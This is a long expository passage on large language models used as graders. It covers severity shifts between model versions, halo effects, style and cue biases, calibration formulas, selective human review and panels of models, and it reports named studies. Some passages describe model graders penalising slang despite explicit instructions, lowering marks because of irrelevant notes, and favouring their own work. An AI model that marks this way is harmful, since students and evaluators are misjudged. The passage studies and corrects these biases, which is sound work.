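| Change of version | Shift in the average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

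If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, the second group would get much lower marks for writing even if its work was just as good. The direction of such changes is hard to predict, since Sonnet became more generous with one update and much harsher with the next. A model's size is no better a guide to how generously it marks. Rangel and Davalos found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave almost the same marks as people on average, while the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.28 points higher than people on a scale of 1 to 6.

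Sunkavalli also split the variation in the Brazilian marks into its sources. Differences between the essays accounted for 60%, and differences in severity between the models for 17%. Another 14% came from models disagreeing about particular essays, and only 8% from a model changing its mark when it graded the same essay again. Averaging a model's repeated marks can reduce only that last 8%.

Much of the 8% was also avoidable, because it came from the temperature setting. Lowering the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the model, and moved no model's average by more than 9 points.

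### Two failed predictions and a reversed result

Sunkavalli predicted that severity would distort comparisons of which model marks best. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each model's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the model's marks on the other half, and ranked the models by weighted kappa before and after. Some pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, while random shuffling could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test could therefore have missed any real effect smaller than about 0.11, which is a large difference between two graders.

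The other failed prediction was that a new version could change a model's severity without changing its agreement with people. In four of the five comparisons, weighted kappa changed as well. Somebody who monitored only kappa would therefore often notice a change, but they wouldn't know whether the marks had gone up or down.

The planned comparison found a stronger halo effect in models than in trained people, but the result reversed when Sunkavalli checked it. After accounting for essay quality, the remaining correlation between a model's sub-scores averaged 0.26, compared with 0.15 for people. However, the models had marked Brazilian essays on five criteria, while the people had marked American essays on different ones.

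Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same American essays on the same criteria as the people. On both sets of essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two people. The models' figures ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 on one set, where the people's were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the models' ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the people's were 0.53 and 0.59. But the measure is unstable. When Sunkavalli had analysed the same people's marks without the models', their figures were between 0.00 and 0.26, so the question remains open.

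### What the remedies fixed

After the planned tests, Sunkavalli tried several remedies. The simplest was to have people mark a sample of essays, then shift the model's other marks by the difference between its average and theirs on that sample. With a sample of 100, this reduced the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, from 191 points to 160. A sample of 30 reduced it to 162. Fitting a straight line, which also corrects the spread of the marks, reduced it to 154.

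These errors are still large. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average mark would produce an error of about 180, less than the models' error before correction. The correlation with people also limits what any straight-line correction can achieve. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the human marks and $r$ the correlation, the smallest possible error is

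$$s\sqrt{1-r^2} = 180\sqrt{1-0.52^2} \approx 154$$

The fitted line therefore did about as well as a straight line can. To do better, a grader would have to agree more closely with people about which essays are good.

Correcting the average made the biggest difference near the pass mark. The share of essays that people passed but Nova Lite failed fell from 56% to 10%. But the share that people failed and Nova Lite passed rose from 1% to 16%, so a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

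Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo in a test of six cheap models, from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli ran all of these tests on the same collections of essays, so they don't show how well a correction would work on another school's essays. The shifts in severity between the Brazilian and American essays suggest that it might not work at all.

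### Slang, grammar and non-native phrasing

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the style of answers while trying to keep their content the same. They wrote 20 mathematics answers, 20 programming answers and 20 argumentative essays in standard academic English. They then made three new versions of each, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language (one maths answer ended "boom x = 4") and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

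Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models from 2024, marked every version from 1 to 10. The prompt included explicit instructions not to take off marks for grammar, spelling, style or informal language. Essays nevertheless lost marks for all three changes:

| Change to the essay | Average loss with Llama | Average loss with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
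| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve combinations of model, subject and style produced a statistically significant loss. Qwen took 0.40 points off maths answers with non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models marked these subjects fairly, but the marks may have been too high for a style penalty to show. Both models gave most of the maths answers nearly 10 out of 10, and their marks had no correlation with the researchers' own, so they weren't distinguishing between better and worse answers. A penalty might appear if stricter instructions made the models use more of the scale.

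The essay result is hard to interpret because no independent reader checked that the rewritten essays were as good as the originals. Slang leaves an equation unchanged, but it may make an argument less precise. Teachers didn't mark the rewritten essays either, so they might have taken off just as much. Jadhav and colleagues included the instruction to ignore style every time, so their experiment shows that it didn't remove the penalty, but not whether it reduced it.

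Models also seem to be strict about language when they are asked to mark it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models consistently gave lower marks than people for grammar and conventions. A student who makes many small mistakes could therefore lose marks for them twice, once under grammar and again under argument.

Models differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama model and some others preferred answers that the researchers had padded out, while a Claude model leaned towards shorter answers and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the models usually preferred the longer one.

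### Notes attached to identical work

A model can give the same answer a different mark when a note is attached to it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) attached short notes to answers, stating for example that GPT-2 had written the answer or that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. The table shows how four kinds of note changed the average mark given by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a scale of 1 to 10.

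| Subject of the note | Favourable note | Unfavourable note |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| What reviewers thought of it | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| How carefully its author had revised it | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| The author's social group | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Seven models all lowered their marks after unfavourable changes, which included notes and some small edits to the answers. The average loss ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable changes had much less effect.

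Some of this could be reasonable, because other reviewers' low opinions are useful evidence when a grader can't confidently judge an answer. But that can't explain why Llama also lowered its marks when 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Llama may have treated the note as part of the answer and marked it down as irrelevant or boastful, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues found a characteristic change in the activations for each kind of unfavourable cue. Adding that change artificially while the model read an unaltered answer lowered the mark as if the cue were there. Subtracting it while the model read an altered answer returned the mark almost to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that these changes can cause the lower marks,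 at least in the small models they examined, but it doesn't explain how the models came to respond this way.

Newer models than those in that experiment are also affected. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of misleading cue, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several.

### Which scale?

In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, the choice of scale made only a modest difference to the agreement between the people's average and the models' average:

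| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The best scale also depended on the task. Agreement was highest on a 0–10 scale for open-ended chat answers and on a 0–100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had only 25 items, so these exceptions may be due to chance.

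The poor result on the 0–10 scale may be partly due to the human marks used as the reference, which were less consistent on that scale. The six male markers agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.84) than on 0–5 (0.90), while the six female markers agreed equally well on both.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) got a different result with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They had the models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were, and compared the ratings with average ratings from 10 to 15 people. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the models' ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.44 points when the models used finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) and 0.55 when they used coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3).

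Part of that advantage comes from rounding. The average of several people's ratings usually falls between two whole numbers, so even a grader that matched this average exactly before rounding would be off by about 0.25 points afterward. On the scale from −3 to 3, models also rated sentences as 0.31 points too toxic on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treated zero as "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. For marking essays or stories, the safest conclusion is that a scale should allow intermediate marks, and that marks on different scales aren't interchangeable.

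### Asking for harshness

Telling a model to be strict lowers its marks, but the size of the effect varies greatly. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a strict prompt lowered the average mark from about 8.5 to 5.5 out of 10. The unfavourable notes had a similar effect whether or not the prompt was strict.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B grade four models' explanations of whether texts were positive or negative, scoring each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Adding three lines that asked for a "harsh but fair" evaluation lowered the models' average scores by only 0.15 to 0.25 points. The original prompt had already asked for very critical evaluations, which may be why the effect was so small. Nearly every explanation still got full marks for relevance.

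The harsh prompt spread the scores out more, and Overton takes this as a sign that it helped the grader make finer distinctions. Under the original prompt, the four models' coherence scores were almost identical, between 4.84 and 4.89. Under the harsh one, the score for GPT-OSS-120B's own explanations fell to 3.63, while the others stayed above 4.3. The harsh prompt may have exposed a real weakness or created a difference that wasn't there, and we would need human scores to tell which.

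In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-weight models grade AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with diabetes. Without a rubric, switching from lenient to strict instructions lowered marks by 1.3 to 3.5 points out of 100, depending on the grader. With a detailed rubric written for each patient, the same switch lowered them by 4.2 to 8.2 points.

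The rubric itself had a much larger effect than the instructions. Average marks for the seven questions ranged from 74 to 78 without it and from 27 to 66 with it. Recommendations from models given medical reference documents led the others by 10 to 17 points without the rubric and by 20 to 72 points with it.

But Baek and colleagues changed two things at once. With the rubric, the grader scored each required element as 0, 1 or 2, and the total was the sum of those scores. Without it, the grader chose a single number out of 100. Either change could have widened the range. Three diabetes specialists approved the rubric, but no clinicians marked the recommendations, so we can't tell how close either set of marks was to an expert's.

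A more detailed prompt can also make a grader stricter, even if it doesn't tell the grader to be strict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models compare answers to very hard questions with the known solutions. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of the models' mistakes with a minimal prompt, but 52% with a long prompt containing principles and examples. The models were right about 96.5% of the time, so they made only about 21 mistakes in 600 answers, and the shift from too lenient to too harsh amounts to about six of those. Giving the models more or less time to reason made no difference.

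In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, models marking several qualities of an essay generally did better with short lists of keywords than with long guidelines. The researchers guess that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another.

Worked examples can help capable models reject bad work. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), models judged edits to charts. With four examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 84% of the faulty edits, up from 64%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 83%, up from 70%. Three open-weight models improved by less than five percentage points or not at all. These figures cover only faulty edits, so they don't show whether the two stronger models also rejected more good ones.

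### Earlier work in the conversation

When a teacher pastes one report after another into the same chat, the model receives all the earlier reports along with the new one, so the prompt changes each time. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of this with Grok-4.1-Fast and 50 reports by their software engineering students. The model marked the reports separately, then in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and then in reverse order. The researchers repeated each procedure three times and averaged the marks.

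When the model marked reports one after another in a single conversation, its marks differed significantly from those it gave each report separately, whichever order the reports came in. The two orders produced similar marks overall, but individual students' marks differed between them, and the intraclass correlation was only 0.53. Marks from the two orders had correlations of 0.37 and 0.51 with separate marks, compared with at least 0.67 between two rounds of separate marking. A student's rank therefore depended partly on where their report came in the order.

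Zhou and colleagues also report that separate marking was better at finding the weakest reports, but the difference is too small to mean much. Judging by the percentages, there were only 12 such reports, and the model placed five of them in its bottom fifth when marking separately and three or four when marking in a conversation.

The cause is unknown. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long conversation distracts the model from the report it is marking, but they found no simple pattern in how the marks changed. The model might also have compared each report with the previous ones, or kept its marks consistent with earlier ones. Running the same conversation with the marks deleted would help separate these explanations.

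An earlier mark for the same piece of work could also influence a model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that showing a model a previous score compromises its independence. Its experiment compares grading with no history, after a note that the work is a revision, and after a note with an earlier score. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so a lower average could mean either that the model moved its mark towards the earlier score or that it marked more harshly because the work had already failed. Either way, a teacher who wants an independent second mark has reason not to show the model the first.

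### Which causes have researchers tested?

One popular explanation for generous marks is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like praise, so the models may learn to praise whatever they receive. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments tests it. It also can't fully explain how models mark, because all eleven models in Sunkavalli's English test marked lower than trained people did, and presumably all of them had been trained this way. A direct test would compare the same model's marks before and after this training.

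There is better evidence that models mark generously when they aren't told what to look for. Adding a patient's rubric sharply lowered marks for treatment recommendations, and adding examples helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reject faulty charts. Both experiments changed the information given to the grader and kept the work the same. Missing information may not be the only cause, since some models remained lenient even with examples.

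Experiments have also confirmed that models respond to surface signs of quality, such as formal language and other people's opinions. Why they do so is less clear. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from formal writing and come to associate slang with low-quality content. They also suggest that Qwen's more multilingual training may have led it to penalize non-native phrasing less than Llama did. But Qwen penalized everything else less too. Its penalty was about two-thirds of Llama's for non-native phrasing and only half of Llama's for grammar mistakes. If multilingual training were the reason, the biggest difference should have been in non-native phrasing. The two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle the question.

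Models may also tend towards particular scores regardless of the quality of the work. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers it marked, and that other models had their own tendencies towards certain scores. Many of those answers may have deserved a 5, so the frequency of that score doesn't prove the model was biased towards it.

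Changing the scale is a better test, because a model that judged the quality and then converted it into a number should give equivalent marks on any scale. In Li and colleagues' grading-scale study, models gave nearly equivalent marks when judging sentence similarity, but their marks for open-ended chat answers had an intraclass correlation of only 0.74 across the three scales. The models were run at a high temperature, though, so some of that inconsistency would have appeared even if they had used the same scale three times.

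No one has confirmed why models tend to avoid very high and very low marks. Rangel and Davalos found the tendency in models of every family and size, so they doubt that one company's training method is responsible. They suggest that rubrics give models too little guidance at the extremes, where good examples are rare. Their experiment couldn't test this because it used a single rubric without examples. A simple test would be to add an example essay for each mark and check whether models give the highest and lowest marks more often.

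## How can the gap be measured and corrected?

People can mark a random sample of the works to estimate how far off the model's marks are, then correct the average mark or pass rate for the whole collection. This *calibration* helps much less with individual works, because the remaining errors differ from one work to the next. People can remove some of those errors by marking the works on which the model is uncertain, but this doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time.

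### Correcting an average mark

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 stories a mark out of 10, and the average is 7.4. People then mark a random sample of 100 of the stories. On that sample, the model's average is 7.3 and the people's is 6.5.

Write $M$ for the model's average on all the stories, and $m$ and $h$ for the model's and the people's averages on the sample. The model marked the sample $m - h = 0.8$ points too high. If it was equally generous to the rest, the corrected average is

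$$M - (m - h) = 7.4 - (7.3 - 6.5) = 6.6$$

The average human mark of 6.5 was already a fair estimate for the whole collection. The correction adds 0.1 because, judging by the model's marks, the sample was slightly weaker than the collection.

The precision of the result depends on how much the model's marks vary and how much the differences between model and people vary. If their standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.5, and we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error is

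$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2}{1000} + \frac{1.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.15$$

so the average that people would have given probably lies between 6.3 and 6.9. (The samples overlap, but allowing for that would change the standard error by less than 0.02.) Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 stories that people marked. Having the model mark another 10,000 would hardly help, while having people mark another 300 would reduce the standard error to about 0.08.

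The model's marks may also add little to the human marks. With the 100 human marks alone, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by 10. If that standard deviation is 2, adding the model's marks reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.15, but if it is 1.5, adding them doesn't reduce it at all. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking, the human marks had a standard deviation of 180 points, and the models' typical error after an offset correction was about 160. At that accuracy, 100 essays marked by both people and a model give at most as precise an estimate as about 127 marked by people alone.

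Subtracting 0.8 from every story's mark would make individual marks only slightly more accurate. It would reduce the root-mean-square error from $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.7$ points to 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the stories would still be more than 1.5 points from the mark people would give.

### Offsets in essay marks

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends this kind of correction for essays. The study compared marks from five open-weight models with human marks on three collections of essays, but didn't apply the correction. Its published figures are enough to estimate the correction's effect, because weighted kappa depends on the size of the offset, the spread of each set of marks and the remaining disagreement. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five models, using the better of two prompts for each kind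 of mark.

| Mark | Mean signed difference | Weighted kappa | Estimated kappa after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (1–5) | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Conventions, such as punctuation (1–5) | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Cohesion (1–5) | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Content (1–5) | +0.02 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Overall quality (1–6) | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Correcting for the model's offset from human marks would help a lot with grammar and conventions, where the model was about a point too harsh. Even then, its typical error for grammar would be about 0.63 points, barely better than the 0.69 from giving every essay the average human mark. For overall quality, the model had almost no offset to correct, but its marks still differed from the human marks by 0.60 points on average.

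The study also calculated how many essays are needed to detect an offset, meaning that a 95% interval for the average difference excludes zero. For most combinations of model, prompt and type of mark, 5 or 10 essays were enough. Tiny offsets required as many as 1,460.

However, detecting an offset takes much less data than measuring it. With five essays, the standard error of Llama's offset for grammar would be about 0.28 points, so a teacher could easily correct by half a point too much or too little. With 100 essays, the standard error would be about 0.06. The sample also has to resemble the essays whose scores the teacher wants to correct, since the models in Sunkavalli's audit had quite different offsets on Brazilian and American essays.

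### Correcting a pass rate

If the sample is random, the same subtraction works for pass rates, with each pass counted as 1 and each fail as 0. But researchers often include extra failures to find out how well the model catches them. They can then use two rates that don't depend on the proportion of failures in the sample. *Sensitivity* is the share of works deserving a pass that the model passes, and *specificity* is the share of works deserving a fail that it fails.

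If a share $p$ of all the works deserve to pass, the model passes some of those and, wrongly, some of the rest. The share it passes is

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a model passes 70% of 1,000 exam scripts, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Then

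$$p = \frac{0.70 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.65} \approx 0.62$$

So about 615 scripts deserved to pass, not 700. The model passed about 585 of those, along with 115 that should have failed, and it failed about 31 that should have passed. The formula gives these totals but can't identify the individual scripts. About one in six of the passes is wrong, and examiners could find the wrong passes only by marking the scripts again.

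The result also depends heavily on the two rates. If the specificity were estimated from only 40 failing scripts, its standard error would be about 0.07, and a change of that size in either direction would move the estimated pass rate to about 57% or 65%. If the grader is close to guessing, the two rates add up to nearly 1, so the denominator is nearly zero and the result is useless. The rates can also change between collections, because a model will catch fewer failures if most are just below the pass mark.

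### Several biases at once

A language model's offset sometimes depends on who wrote the work, how long it is or which question it answers. *Skewed Score*, a 2025 paper by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates these effects together.

Their method assumes that each mark comes from a position $\phi$ on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. For a grader $g$ marking an answer by an author $a$, one version is

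$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1(g) + \beta_2(a) + \beta_3(g, a)$$

$\beta_1$ is the grader's leniency, $\beta_2$ is how good the author's answers generally are, and $\beta_3$ is any further tendency of this grader to score this author higher or lower. If the authors are language models, comparing values of $\beta_3$ can reveal self-preference without confusing it with general leniency or better answers.

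Cutpoints divide the continuous scale into the available marks. If $c_j$ is the cutpoint between the marks $j$ and $j+1$, the probability of a mark higher than $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi - c_j)}}$$

For example, suppose an answer's position for one grader is at the cutpoint between 6 and 7, so that grader gives it 7 or more half the time. A more severe grader whose $\phi$ is lower by 0.5 would do so 38% of the time. The same difference in severity changes fewer marks near the ends of the scale, because nobody can give less than the lowest mark or more than the highest.

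The method can also help explain poor agreement. In one example by Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agreed. When the researchers removed the estimated differences in severity, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently harsher than others. In another example, they estimated separately how strongly a person and a model favoured longer answers. Longer answers are sometimes better, so only the model's preference for length beyond the person's is evidence of bias.

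All of these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but aren't evidence of how real graders behave. The method needs more data for each effect it includes. In the self-preference example, the uncertainty intervals partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a definite conclusion would need more data. All the graders in the examples share one set of cutpoints, so the model would need an extra term for a grader that compresses its marks.

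### Stretching compressed marks

A straight line fitted to the double-marked sample can correct both the offset and the spread of the marks, but nobody can choose a line that gives both the smallest errors and the right spread. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the human marks and $r$ their correlation with the model's. The line with the smallest errors produces marks with a standard deviation of $rs$, which is always narrower than the human spread unless the correlation is perfect. Stretching the marks until their spread matches the human one gives a larger typical error of

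$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

At the correlation of about 0.52 found in Sunkavalli's audit, correction can reduce the error to 154 points at best, but the corrected marks would have a standard deviation of only about 94, compared with 180 for people's marks. Stretching the marks to restore the full spread would raise the error to about 176. A school that wants the most accurate mark for each essay should therefore accept a narrower spread. A school that needs roughly the right number of distinctions should stretch the marks, knowing that some distinctions will go to the wrong students.

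Adjusting the grader's scores with a straight-line formula can't change the order of the works, except by reversing it. Improving the order requires a better grader, such as a model trained on human marks, or a better way of using the grader, such as having it compare poems in small batches.

### Five ways to use a rubric

Better instructions might prevent errors that a formula can't repair. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, an American research organisation. They compared five methods:

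- giving the model the experts' rubric in a single prompt
- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- asking about each required item separately and adding up the yes-or-no answers
- splitting the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- using software called DSPy to search for the wording with the smallest errors on artificial examples

The methods were tested on 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. Experts marked the essays, biology answers and DNA orders, and three people marked each response to a harmful request. The language models used as graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives GPT-4.1's mean absolute error as a percentage of the grading scale.

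| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Separate items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the single rubric with GPT-4.1, and several did much worse, so Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. They also report that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that reduction came from using better models rather than from the rubric. The figure compares the five models with weaker graders that used the same rubric, such as GPT-4.1 nano and an older open-weight model called Prometheus.

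Some of the worst results may reflect faulty prompts. With DSPy, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA orders (18.8%), and with the rewritten rubric, four had almost the same error on harmful requests. These prompts most likely led the models to give nearly every work the same mark. Dev and colleagues suggest that DSPy adapted the prompt too closely to the artificial examples, in which case real marked examples might work better.

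Asking about each item separately seemed to help weaker models. On the biology answers, it reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26% to 16% and of GPT-4o mini from 18% to 15%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. The samples were small, and only Haiku's improvement was large compared with the uncertainty. Weaker models may lose track of long lists (the biology answers had up to 22 required items) that stronger models can follow.

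Narrow yes-or-no criteria worked well in the Belgian mathematics exams, where examiners could list specific steps to look for. The weighted criteria in the RAND study split up broad judgments about essays and harmful requests, so its results don't contradict the Belgian ones. The RAND study also didn't test models with built-in reasoning, which may handle complicated rubrics better.

### Sending uncertain marks to people

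If a model marks the same answer more than once and gives it different marks, at least some of those marks must be wrong. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) use this to decide which answers people should mark. They tested this on 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course. Each answer could earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

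Korthals and colleagues had three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b, each mark every answer 20 times. They used the most common mark as the model's final mark, and the share of the 20 marks that agreed with it as the model's certainty. When certainty was below 0.7, meaning that fewer than 14 marks agreed, they simulated regrading by a person, replacing the model's mark with one that one of their human graders had already given. They chose this threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

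Single markings were too harsh on average. Taking the most common of the 20 marks reduced the harshness but didn't remove it. With regrading, gpt-oss-20b's marks were correct about 89% of the time, GPT-5 nano's 87% and GPT-4.1 nano's 78%. Pooling all three models' marks and regrading the uncertain answers made the marks 93% correct, within the range for individual people (91% to 95%).

With regrading, the pooled system also avoided very large errors. Without it, one student's grade was 3.2 points out of 10 below the range of the human graders. With it, no grade was more than 0.4 points outside that range. People would have spent 26% to 58% less time marking. The individual models often saved more time, in some cases over 80%, but only because they gave many wrong marks high confidence and so sent fewer answers to people.

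The comparison with people is somewhat circular. A mark counted as correct if it was the most common one among the human graders, so each grader helped set the standard they were judged by. Three of the four test assignments had only three graders, and if they all gave different marks, all three marks counted as correct. This favours the human graders, and also any system that passes more answers to them for grading.

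### Errors that repeated marking can't find

A model that misunderstands a rubric may make the same mistake all 20 times. Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers, each of which could plausibly get one of two marks:

| Answers | Chance that one marking is right | Sent to people | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear answers | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 borderline answers | 60% | 74 | 1 |
| 100 misunderstood answers | 5% | 0 | 100 |

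The expected numbers in the table are calculated assuming a threshold of 14 out of 20 and people who make no mistakes. People mark 74 answers and remove nearly all the inconsistent errors, but every answer the model misunderstood keeps its wrong mark. Having the model mark each answer 200 times instead of 20 wouldn't help, because about 95% of its marks for a misunderstood answer would still be the same wrong one.

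Stronger models show signs of this problem too. When Korthals and colleagues had GPT-5 mark each test answer seven times, its marks were very consistent whether or not they were right, so regrading improved them only slightly. The researchers suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human checks unnecessary, but that would have to be because the models make few mistakes, since repeated marking revealed few of GPT-5's mistakes.

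In *SCOPE* (2026), a study of pairwise comparison, certainty was an even poorer guide. Models judged each pair five times, and in five of six tests, agreement among the five votes separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because five votes give a much coarser measure than 20, and choosing between two texts is a different task from marking code. But they show that anyone who plans to rely on a model's certainty should first test whether it predicts accuracy on their task.

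Verdicts are harder to keep consistent when they depend on many criteria. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion, so one changed rating can reverse the verdict. If a grader had a 2% chance of changing its rating on each of ten criteria, at least one rating would change about 18% of the time.

People also need to mark a random sample of the answers that the system didn't send them, to find confident errors. In the example above, 101 of the remaining 926 marks are wrong, so a sample of 100 would reveal about 11 of them. The answers people have already regraded can't replace this sample, because the system picked them for being unusual. An offset calculated from them alone could be badly wrong for the rest.

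People's time is best spent on works that they can judge reliably and models can't. Cong and colleagues looked for such works among the news summaries in SummEval. They measured how far each mark was from the one expected given the summary's quality and the grader's severity. These deviations had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between people and 17 small open-weight models. The models' marks were most erratic when judging a summary's consistency with its article, and people's when judging its coherence. Features such as length partly predicted which judgments would be easy for people and hard for models, and Cong and colleagues suggest sending those to people.

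### Panels of models

Using several models as graders reduces the errors that differ between them. Suppose each of $k$ models has errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the error in their average mark is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Extra models shrink only the second term. The table shows the panel's error as a percentage of a single model's.

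| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 74% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 91% | 89% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of models would be less accurate than averaging three independent ones. Averaging also doesn't reduce an offset or a blind spot that all the models share, such as when six models overlooked the broken rules in Chinese verse.

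The 17 models that Cong and colleagues tested gave combined estimates of the summaries' quality with a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the eight people. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, their estimates should have had a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.86} = 0.90$, but the actual correlation was 0.37. Much of the gap came from including the crowdworkers and the smallest models, since the larger models agreed much better with the experts. Adding more models like the original 17 would have made the combined estimates more precise but hardly any closer to the people's.

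A panel can also be worse than its best member. Suppose one model is right about 90% of answers and two others about 70%, with independent errors. The majority is right when both weaker models are right, or when exactly one is and the strong model agrees with it:

$$0.7^2 + (2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3) \times 0.9 \approx 0.87$$

The panel's accuracy is lower than the strong model's 90%, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote it. In a study by Korthals and colleagues, the majority vote of GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral 25.01 (a model for writing code) was likewise less accurate than GPT-5 alone.

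The same panel was more useful for deciding what people should check. Its members disagreed on some answers that GPT-5 had confidently marked wrong, so those answers went to a person. Once people had regraded the answers each system flagged, the panel was more accurate than GPT-5 on all four assignments, but it required people to mark many more answers. Some of the improvement must have come from using more human marks. A fairer test would give both systems the same amount of human time, for example by having people regrade randomly chosen answers as well as the ones GPT-5 was unsure about.

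Panels can also dilute self-preference. If one of three graders gives its own work 0.6 extra points and the others are neutral, the panel's average rises by only 0.2. Panels dilute it best when the models come from different developers, since related models often favour one another's work. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, as Grayzel's three cheap models sometimes were about olympiad proofs.
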